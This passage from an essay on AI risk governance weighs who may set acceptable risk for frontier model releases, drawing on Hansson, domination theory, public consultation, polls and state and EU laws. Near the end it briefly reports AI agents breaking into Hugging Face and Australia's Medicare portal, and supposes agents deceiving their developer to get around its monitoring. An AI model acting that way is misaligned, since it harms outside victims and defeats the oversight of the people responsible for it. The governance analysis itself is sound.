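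One response is to require consent only above a certain level of risk. According to Hansson, the usual proposals for risks of death are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. The release's risk is well below both. But these thresholds reflect what people have tended to accept, and a theory of rights gives no reason to pick either. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, pointed out that if a tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, it has no natural place for a cut-off. Ten such releases would also raise each non-user's risk to 1 in a million.

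*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers limiting the right to risks above a cut-off, or letting people infringe it if they compensate those affected. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right probably can't be defended unless someone can explain where the cut-off should be. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries to rescue the right by rethinking risk, separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for it to happen.

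Another option is to ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, where nobody knew whether they would be a user or a non-user. Someone who cared about the average result would accept the release, because the net gain is about $8 for each of the 1.1 billion people, but someone determined to avoid the worst result, which is death, might reject it. Hansson sees no agreed way to choose between these attitudes, so whether there is hypothetical consent depends on which one the philosopher assumes.

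Contractualists, who think a policy has to be justifiable to each person individually, face a related problem of when to compare people's complaints. Before the release, a non-user's risk of death is worth about $1 if a life is valued at $10 million, while a ban would cost a user $100, so the user has the stronger complaint. Afterwards, someone has died so that others could each gain $100, and the victim's complaint is far stronger. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends comparing complaints afterwards as a serious option, but acknowledges that this seems to forbid many valuable activities that most people accept, such as driving.

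### Hansson's fair system of risk

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, then looks for the conditions that override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of rules, each of which would allow someone to expose a person to a risk:

1. The risk brings a greater benefit to somebody. This is cost-benefit analysis, and it lets some people gain at others' expense.
2. The risk brings a greater benefit to the person exposed. This would stop almost all traffic, since a stranger's driving rarely helps the pedestrians it endangers.
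3. The risk meets the second rule, or several people share the same risk under an arrangement that benefits the person exposed. Drivers can now endanger each other, but people can't trade different kinds of risk.
4. The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Someone can live near a factory whose products she never buys, while people elsewhere live near the factory that supplies her.
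5. The system is also equitable. Without this condition, a society could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

The release passes the first rule and fails the second and third. Whether it passes the fourth depends on what else the non-users get. Suppose AI also speeds up medical research, and the speedup is worth $3 to each of them. After subtracting $1 for the risk, each is $2 better off. Without that benefit, the company could pay them $3 each, which would cost $3 billion, or $30 of each user's $100 gain.

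The fifth rule is harder to apply, because Hansson requires a fair share of the advantages but doesn't say what share is fair. With the $3 payment, each non-user gains $2 overall and each user keeps $70. Dividing the $9 billion surplus equally would give everyone about $8 and require the company to pay each non-user about $9. Few people would demand that much equality from a product launch, but $2 for non-users seems stingy next to $70 for users when only the non-users risk death.

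The word "system" is vague enough that a developer could justify almost any release by counting all of modern medicine as part of the system, since nearly everyone gains from medicine. Nearly every release would fail Hansson's rule if the system were only the model being released. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail. For AI, a sensible boundary would be the whole frontier industry, including its accidents and the benefits that reach outsiders. Future benefits that a company hopes for shouldn't count in full.

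Anthropic's test of costs and benefits "from the perspective of the world at large" is close to Hansson's first rule. To meet the later rules, the company would have to report who receives the benefits and who bears the risks, and change that distribution if the same people kept losing.

### Living at someone else's mercy

Suppose the company does pay each non-user $3. It still released the model without asking them, and next month it could release a more dangerous one. Some philosophers think this is wrong even if everyone is better off.

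The argument comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, its best-known living defender, holds that a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, a condition he calls domination. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The master could start tomorrow, so the slave depends on his goodwill.

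*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) applies the idea to risk. One of its cases is a trial of self-driving cars in Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres in 2018. A car had nearly hit one couple's ten-year-old son. "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," his mother said. Companies had moved such trials from California to Arizona because Arizona's rules were looser, and no law required them to consult the neighbours. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the family had a complaint even though the boy was unhurt, because their safety depended on decisions they could not influence.

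One proposal would add a condition to Hansson's rule, making it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the social system in which the risk is imposed involves no domination. Compensation alone does not meet this condition, because a person can be paid and remain just as powerless. People exposed to the risk also need some control over the decision, such as a part in making it, a way to challenge it, or institutions that can check whoever imposes the risk.

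An AI developer resembles the kind master in that it may follow a strict safety framework for years but can also rewrite that framework, as Anthropic has done repeatedly. The comparison is imperfect because courts and governments can sometimes stop or punish developers. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, and these checks reduce it, mostly for Americans.

They also describe how powerless people try to please whoever controls their safety. Limited release could encourage this. A hospital that hopes for early access to a model like Mythos has a reason not to criticise Anthropic, even if Anthropic would never hold the criticism against it.

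Altman's complaint about a single laboratory handing out the benefits of AI is also partly a complaint about domination. Broad access gives users more control over their own lives, but non-users gain no control over which models the company releases.

Critics could object that this theory condemns too much, since even a stranger who throws a frisbee in a park puts other visitors at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that domination always counts against imposing a risk, but that other considerations can outweigh it. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. The weaker claim in their reply is more plausible, but it means the release's $9 billion surplus could in principle outweigh the domination, and they offer no way to compare the two.

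The table applies the main tests to the original release, in which non-users receive neither payment nor any other benefit.

| Test | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit exceeds total harm | Passes by $9 billion | A higher risk, or a higher value on each life |
| Everyone consents | Almost certainly fails | Nothing practical |
| Each person's risk is below 1 in a million | Passes | Ten or more similar releases |
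| Justifiable to each person before the outcome | Passes, $100 against $1 | A much smaller benefit to each user |
| Justifiable to each person after the outcome | Fails if anyone dies | A benefit to someone comparable to a life |
| Part of a fair system that benefits those exposed | Fails | Payments or other benefits that reach non-users |
| Free from domination | Fails if the company can release at will | Outside checks, and a say for non-users |

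The release passes the tests about the size of the risk but mostly fails those about the people who bear it. A safer model would improve the first group of results but do little to change the last row, since the company would still be free to choose.

### Input, process and results

Political scientists have studied a similar question about governments. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. A decision can be legitimate because the people it binds took part in it or elected those who made it (input), or because it solves those people's common problems (results). In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added the quality of the process between input and results, including whether it is competent, open and accountable and whether officials listen to those affected.

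Schmidt argued that strong input and good results can each partly make up for weakness in the other. Even an excellent process can't make up for missing input or bad results, but a corrupt or secretive one damages the legitimacy of both.

This is awkward for AI companies because they have made the most progress on process. Outsiders have almost no input, and the results so far are mixed, with useful products and no catastrophe but several break-ins.

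Scharpf and Schmidt were writing mainly about the European Union, whose citizens belong to it and vote. People outside an AI company do neither, so the company should find it harder than the EU does to justify its authority by results alone. Even an independent, unelected central bank gets its power to set interest rates from a legislature or treaty, and lawmakers can take that power back.

### OpenAI's concession

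In 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first safety framework, Andrea Miotti objected in *Taking control* that such a policy let a company "decide what level of risk is worth incurring". Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, was writing for governments just before the first international AI safety summit. He also complained that the frameworks presumed a model was safe until auditors proved otherwise, and that no one could enforce them. He quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and a co-author, who had written that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether or how to build transformative AI.

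California's law has since partly addressed the complaint about enforcement, but companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. Miotti wanted governments to create a multinational consortium with a monopoly on the most advanced AI research. Under his plan, companies doing less advanced but still risky work would have to show that the risk of extinction was below an acceptable level. Governments would then make the decision instead of companies, but they would have to agree on the level, and not all of them are elected.

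In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), a blueprint for American federal law, OpenAI accepts the principle that representative government should decide how society manages frontier risks, "not … private companies acting alone". It adds that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI innovation.

The detailed proposals are a smaller concession. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

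This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an elected government could write the rules and leave companies to apply them, as it does for carmakers. But the government would decide how much risk is acceptable only if its rules set a limit, and the blueprint has none. Companies would have to "explain why any residual risks are appropriately managed", so each would still decide for itself what counts as appropriate. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which could stop a state from setting its own limit.

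### Five defences of company frameworks

A company can defend its authority by pointing out that the law leaves the decision to it. People in free societies don't usually need permission for what the law allows, and California's elected legislators deliberately left developers to design their own risk management. But the law may leave the decision to a company only because legislators haven't acted, or because the company moved its work to wherever the rules were loosest, as happened with self-driving cars in Arizona. A defender could reply that legislators can always step in, so their inaction carries some weight. That reply is fair for California, which considered the matter and passed a law. It is weaker for Congress, which has not passed one, and weakest as an answer to people abroad, who elected neither legislature.

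Expertise is a better argument for giving companies a role. They know their models, and a badly informed public decision could be more dangerous than a well-informed private one. But knowing more doesn't by itself confer authority over others. The philosopher David Estlund put the objection to the expert this way: you may be correct, but what makes you boss? Hansson adds that laypeople are rational to allow for the chance that the experts are wrong, and that this chance may be the largest part of the risk as laypeople see it.

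Facts and values are hard to separate, since engineers make value judgements whenever they choose a safety margin. This is a reason to keep the company's engineers involved, but they could still work within a limit that somebody else had set. Companies also don't have all the expertise. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that the federal government has classified intelligence and knowledge of weapons that no private company can match.

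Companies also act faster than states. They release new models every few months, while a law can take years. Speed is a very good reason to let a company stop a model without asking anyone, but a much weaker reason to let it release one. Delaying a release by a month rarely endangers the public the way another month of an uncontrolled attack would.

Waiting sometimes causes harm, for example when defenders need a model to repair software before attackers catch up. A government can address this by setting rules in advance and reviewing models by a deadline. OpenAI proposes such a deadline, but if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Outsiders would then bear the risk of an underfunded agency. A short automatic extension for the most dangerous models would distribute that risk more fairly.

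Defenders can also point to good results. Hundreds of millions of people use these models and no catastrophe has followed. Hansson has a useful example of why this proves little. An engineer sends a heavy load across a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the bridge holds. Most people would still say she was wrong to do it. A short record also tells outsiders very little about rare disasters. If the industry ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, the chance of three years without one would be:

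0.99³ ≈ 97%

The record is more informative about common harms such as fraud and minor hacks, which happen often enough for researchers to measure whether safeguards work. A company could therefore reasonably claim credit for reducing them. These are roughly the harms that Altman thinks the world should accept. But someone independent would have to measure the reduction, and the benefits would have to reach the victims as well as the users.

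The last defence is that companies publish their reasons, which becomes a real check when someone outside the company can demand an answer and act on it. Anthropic's Risk Reports let outsiders see much of the argument for going ahead, which few other private firms offer. But a resident who receives a detailed explanation of why a factory will pollute her street has no more power to stop it than she had before. Publication still matters a lot, because journalists, courts and legislators can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

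Together, these defences justify a large role for companies in testing models, designing safeguards and stopping dangerous work, but they don't justify letting companies set the limit on risk to other people. If nobody else has set a limit, a company has good reason to adopt a cautious one in the meantime and to make it easy for a public body to replace.

### Conditions that several theories share

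The theories disagree about totals, consent and timing, but several of them support the same practical conditions:

- **The people exposed should benefit.** Hansson requires this of the system as a whole. A contractualist who judges a risk in advance would also find it easier to justify to someone who gains from it.
- **Someone who answers to those people should set the limit.** This provides the input that Scharpf describes and removes the unchecked choice that Pettit objects to. It also matches what OpenAI says about representative government, but people in other countries would need a channel too.
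- **Outsiders should be able to challenge a decision in time to change it.** Maheshwari and Nyholm see such challenges as a remedy for domination, and Schmidt counts openness to those affected as part of a good process.
- **The decider should publish its evidence and reasons.** Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the benefits are fairly shared or whether a challenge is worth making.
- **Victims should receive compensation.** Endörfer, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sees it as an essential part of any compromise between banning a very beneficial activity and leaving its victims to bear the loss.
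- **Nobody should risk more damage than they could realistically repair.** *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a principle of this kind. Fewer theories support it directly, but it follows naturally from a duty to compensate, and it is the hardest condition for a developer to meet, because no company could repair a pandemic.

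## What say the public has had

Outsiders can influence a release only if someone asks for their views and has to act on the answer. Companies, governments and pollsters have asked the public about AI many times since 2023, but few respondents had any power over what happened next.

A company can inform people about a decision, as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. It can consult them, asking for their views while staying free to ignore them. It can share the decision with them, so that the outcome depends partly on their answer. Or it can give them a veto. The American planner Sherry Arnstein described a longer version of this scale in 1969. She regarded informing and consulting as tokenism when people got nothing more, because they could speak but couldn't make anyone act on what they said.

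Some communities hold vetoes over dangerous technology. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 let a municipality refuse to host a nuclear plant. American towns and counties can often block an AI data centre by refusing planning permission. In September 2026, 72% of Americans opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March, according to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, a report for the South Korean news agency Newspim. A town may therefore be able to block the data centre where a company would train its models but have no say in whether the company releases them.

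Companies mostly just inform outsiders about release decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave almost all of the twelve companies 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10% for saying that it drew on research and on information from industry forums, neither of which involves the public. These scores cover only what the companies' 2025 frameworks mention.

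### What experts think of companies setting thresholds

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, worked with GovAI and Oxford researchers on a survey about who should set thresholds for advanced AI (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024, scoring 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

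| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |

The first statement in the table had the lowest score in the survey. The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (+1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54).

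They were less enthusiastic about input from the general public, which scored +0.66, than about input from academic and research institutions (+1.43), AI companies (+1.12) or the people most affected by the risks (+1.04).

Private-sector participants also wanted less outside scrutiny. They averaged 0.50 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. Only about 25 participants said they worked in the private sector. The confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.31 to 1.35, so its direction is more certain than its size. The private sector also includes many firms that don't develop frontier models.

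These results show the views of a group of specialists, not those of the people exposed to the risks. Of the 379 people invited, 268 came from the OECD's own network of experts, and nearly a third of those who gave their location lived in the United States. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good tool.

The OECD ran a separate online consultation that summer. It was open to anyone, but only 45 people responded. They don't represent any wider population, and many were probably specialists too, since 11 of them recommended the same technical paper on risk thresholds, by Koessler and colleagues. Twelve stressed expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. Both exercises count as consultation, but the OECD doesn't set any company's thresholds, so it had no decision of its own to change.

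### What companies have asked the public

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways for the public to shape how AI systems behave. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. OpenAI changed the Model Spec in some places where people disagreed with it and rejected other suggestions.

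In 2023, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, run with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model, and trained a small test model on it. About half of this public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written itself.

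The participants therefore shared the decision about the test model, although Anthropic and its partner chose the question and removed statements they considered unsuitable. For Claude, the model Anthropic sells, the exercise was only a consultation. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a community forum with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts before giving their opinions on how human-like chatbots should be and where chatbots should get the views they offer. In 2025, the lab began working with several companies, including Meta and Cohere, to organise a similar forum on AI agents.

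These exercises covered how a model should behave toward its users, but not how much danger its release should be allowed to create for other people. The closest to a safety framework was a 2023 project in which the Collective Intelligence Project, working with OpenAI, asked 1,000 Americans which AI risks concerned them most. The answers could have helped decide which harms to track, but they did not set a limit on any of those harms.

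Companies may have started with chatbot behaviour because people can judge it from experience and changing it costs little, whereas a release threshold could cost a company months of sales. But users already have some influence over chatbot behaviour because they can switch to a competitor. Someone whose hospital suffers a cyberattack can't influence the company that way if they never used its product.

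### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A British version with 11 members, the People's Panel on AI, followed the events around the first international AI safety summit in 2023. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI.

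Taiwan has the clearest example of an assembly that led to a change in the law. In 2024, its digital ministry invited people by text message and chose about 450 for an online assembly on scams and misleading content, including deepfake advertisements. Later that year, parliament passed a law requiring online platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements, one of the measures the participants had discussed. The assembly had no formal power, so the government could have ignored it.

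| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | Level of participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten funded teams and the people they recruited | Ways to gather views on how AI should behave | Consulted |
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Shared the decision on a test model; consulted on Claude |
| Meta's community forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | How chatbots present themselves and their views | Consulted |
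| Belgium's citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 residents | AI policy | Consulted |
| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | About 450 people | Scams and misleading content | Consulted; a law followed |
| OECD survey and consultation, 2024 | 166 experts and 45 volunteers | Thresholds for advanced AI | Consulted |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | How models should respond | Consulted |

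Of the exercises in the table, only the OECD's dealt directly with thresholds, and it heard mainly from specialists.

### What the 2026 polls can support

Polls reach a much broader group, and in the United States they show strong support for outside checks. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed it. Nearly three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. According to 최, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points.

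Support was just as broad before OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults published on 13 July, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment and 80% favoured federal power to block a risky one. Only 9% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public.

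Opinions on a pause are harder to interpret. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Austin doesn't give the exact question, the sample or the dates. The 63% also covers two proposals, so it may include people who mainly object to data centres.

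In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options on the pace of AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may support a pause for a particular purpose but reject an indefinite ban. Some who would accept a pause may also prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one.

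Whom people want in charge also depends on how the question is asked. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a poll that had 1,001 registered voters choose who should oversee AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26% and Congress 24%, differences within the margin of error. In the May poll reported in Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), voters could assign a lot of responsibility to several institutions. Of 1,002 voters, 54% said the industry should have "a great deal" and 51% said the same of the federal government.

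The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, using only forced-choice questions. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for stricter AI policy and chose the alternatives, but its result is consistent with polls by Quinnipiac and Verasight.

Even an overwhelming majority in a poll can't authorise a particular level of risk. "Independent safety standards" could allow a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Respondents didn't choose between these levels, hear the evidence or take responsibility for the result. They also can't consent on behalf of people who disagreed, or of people in other countries whom the poll didn't include.

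Austin argues that most people would reject Sam Altman's willingness to accept some harm in return for AI's benefits. The polls don't establish this, because someone could accept some fraud in exchange for better medicine and still want independent standards. Still, they make it hard for a company to claim that the public is content to leave safety to its executives.

### Four objections to giving the public more power

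Some experts in the OECD survey warned that the public, including the people most at risk, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. That is a good reason not to ask randomly chosen citizens whether a biology test is reliable. But the experts surveyed didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold, partly because the choice depends on how much harm people should tolerate.

The public also seems to understand the relative sizes of the risks better than the objection suggests. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters on 18 possible harms. Voters rated the harms as more likely and more severe than the experts did. Yet both groups saw a similar pattern, with existential disasters less likely than economic or ethical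 harms but much worse if they happened. The researchers couldn't tell whether the voters were too worried or the experts too relaxed. Only 120 of the 8,000 experts they emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical of the field.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to public involvement when the decision concerns one particular model than when it sets a general limit. A company can't tell a public meeting exactly how its model helped with a pathogen, or describe unpatched software flaws. But people can set a general limit without these details if they know how many deaths an attack could cause, how uncertain the estimates are and what stronger safeguards would cost. Specialists with security clearance could then check whether a model met the limit and publish the conclusion without the dangerous details.

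The people exposed to these risks also live all over the world. An American assembly would leave most of them out, and even Meta's forum covered only four countries. Organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change tried to solve this in 2021 by choosing 100 people through a worldwide lottery. An AI assembly of that size that matched the world's population would have about four Americans and 18 Indians. American politicians might not accept its conclusions, since voters in Fox News' May poll split 51% to 49% on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries. National assemblies that worked from the same evidence might be more practical, although people in countries without one would still have no say.

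The most serious objection is that companies could use consultation to appear democratic while keeping full control of releases. A developer could, for example, hold a well-run forum on chatbot manners and advertise its commitment to democracy. The risk is greatest when the company pays for the exercise, picks the question and decides afterwards which recommendations to use. An independent organiser should therefore choose the participants and let them add questions. The company should state before they meet which decision their recommendations will affect, and afterwards publish a reply to each one it rejects. People have good reason to refuse to take part if a company won't say in advance what the exercise could change.

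### What a panel could decide

A public panel would be most useful for the value judgements that companies now make alone, such as how much harm to tolerate. In the biology example, the company allowed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. A panel could choose a different limit, and could decide whether an attack that kills 10,000 should have to be ten or a hundred times rarer.

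The panel could also set rules about who bears the risk. In the earlier example, specialists can estimate that a safeguard would cost a developer $3 billion and spare outsiders $2.5 billion in expected losses, but they have no special authority to decide whether the developer should pay the extra $500 million to protect people who gain little from the release. The panel could adopt a general rule for such cases, such as requiring any safeguard that costs less than twice the expected losses it prevents.

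The burden of proof may matter more than the limit. Depending on the assumptions, the risk from the model in the biology example could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 a year. If critics have to prove that the model exceeds the limit of 1 in 100,000, the company can release it, because the lowest estimate is well within the limit. If the company has to prove that the model meets the limit, it can't release the model, because the highest estimate is 1,000 times too high. The evidence is the same in both cases, so more expertise about the model won't settle who should bear the burden of proof.

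Specialists should still estimate how many groups are trying to build a weapon, work out which test score indicates danger and check whether a filter stops nine attempts in ten. They should also handle emergencies, because a panel couldn't meet in time. The panel wouldn't have to approve every release. It could set the limits once, then review them every year or two and after any serious accident.

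Someone would still have to put the panel's recommendations into force. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge considered the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and voters made the final decision in a 2018 referendum. As a more modest start, an AI company's board could adopt the panel's limits in advance and promise not to release a model that exceeded them without the panel's agreement. That would give outsiders a real share in the decision, but the board could later withdraw its promise.

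## What governments now decide about releases

A legislature could set a limit on risk that no company's board could withdraw, but none of the main laws on frontier models does so. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require developers to manage severe risks under a written framework, but they largely let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The US government has gone further without a new law. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

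### Four laws that require a framework

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models. Developers have to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act sets no limit on the risk that remains.

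Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories write their own criteria for accepting a systemic risk, justify them in their frameworks and promise not to release a model that fails them. They also send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

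Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. In the biology example, the new model carried a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, so a company whose own criteria allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance could release it. The Commission could then argue that the company had failed in its legal duty to reduce the risk, and demand stronger safeguards. That would in effect set a stricter limit, but only for that model and probably after people had started using it.

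California gives its officials no comparable power. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but it sets no maximum probability and lets developers choose their own thresholds.

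A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. It can leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

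New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two laws now require identical frameworks.

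The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban. "Unreasonable" is no more precise than words like "sufficiently" and "adequate" in company frameworks, but judges, not developers, would have interpreted it.

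The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, creates a specialised regulator within the Department of Financial Services. This new office can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. The office probably can't set a limit on risk, because the law doesn't contain one.

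Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and whether its senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The developer publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

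| Law | Who sets the acceptable risk | Who checks | What a breach can cost | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, though the Commission can object | The Commission's AI Office, which can test models itself | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; loss of the European market | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
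| California's SB 53 | The developer | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The developer | An independent auditor hired by the developer; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 |

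### What a broken promise costs

All three American laws require a developer to comply with its own framework, so a company that ignores a published commitment can now face a penalty. The penalty is small, however. Suppose a developer promised to use the $3 billion safeguard from the first section and then left it out. California could fine it $1 million for the violation. The state might find other violations, such as a false claim that the company had installed the safeguard, but it would take 3,000 to cancel out the saving. If the company had $50 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

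The American laws also penalise broken promises regardless of how dangerous the model is. A company that promises to keep the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 100,000 breaks the law if it releases a model with a risk of 1 in 50,000. If a second company promises only "appropriate" safeguards and releases a model with a risk of 1 in 10,000, it has probably complied, although its model is five times as dangerous. An Illinois auditor could truthfully report that the second company followed its framework. Companies therefore have a legal reason to keep numbers out of their frameworks. Most already avoided numbers before these laws existed, but the laws could make that harder to change.

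Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties, and New York and Illinois explicitly give private citizens no right to sue under their laws. Members of the public can report serious incidents to the responsible agency in each state, but the agency may choose not to review their reports.

The definition of a serious incident is also narrow. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Stolen weights or a model that escapes control count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody and cost far less than the law's $1 billion threshold. OpenAI would probably have had to report them only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring. The deception would also have had to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show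 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California, not to the victims. New York and Illinois shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use the same definition.

### Whether legislators were right to leave the limit to companies

Before any of these laws existed, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) argued against leaving such choices to companies. The paper examined the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act and focused mainly on systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. A company that accepts an error rate in such a system accepts that some people will suffer discrimination. The paper argued that the company is then weighing one person's rights against someone else's cost savings, which is normally a job for legislatures and the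 highest courts.

They also warned that numbers can make a value judgement look scientifically neutral. Developers hold much of the relevant knowledge, so outsiders can't easily repeat or contest their calculations. A legislature that asks companies only for their own thresholds solves neither problem.

European courts have a test for such conflicts that could be useful for releases. A restriction on a fundamental right must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim. It must also be proportionate, and it must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim. A developer held to this standard would need to show that a stronger filter or a limited release couldn't deliver most of the benefit at lower risk. None of the three American laws requires that comparison.

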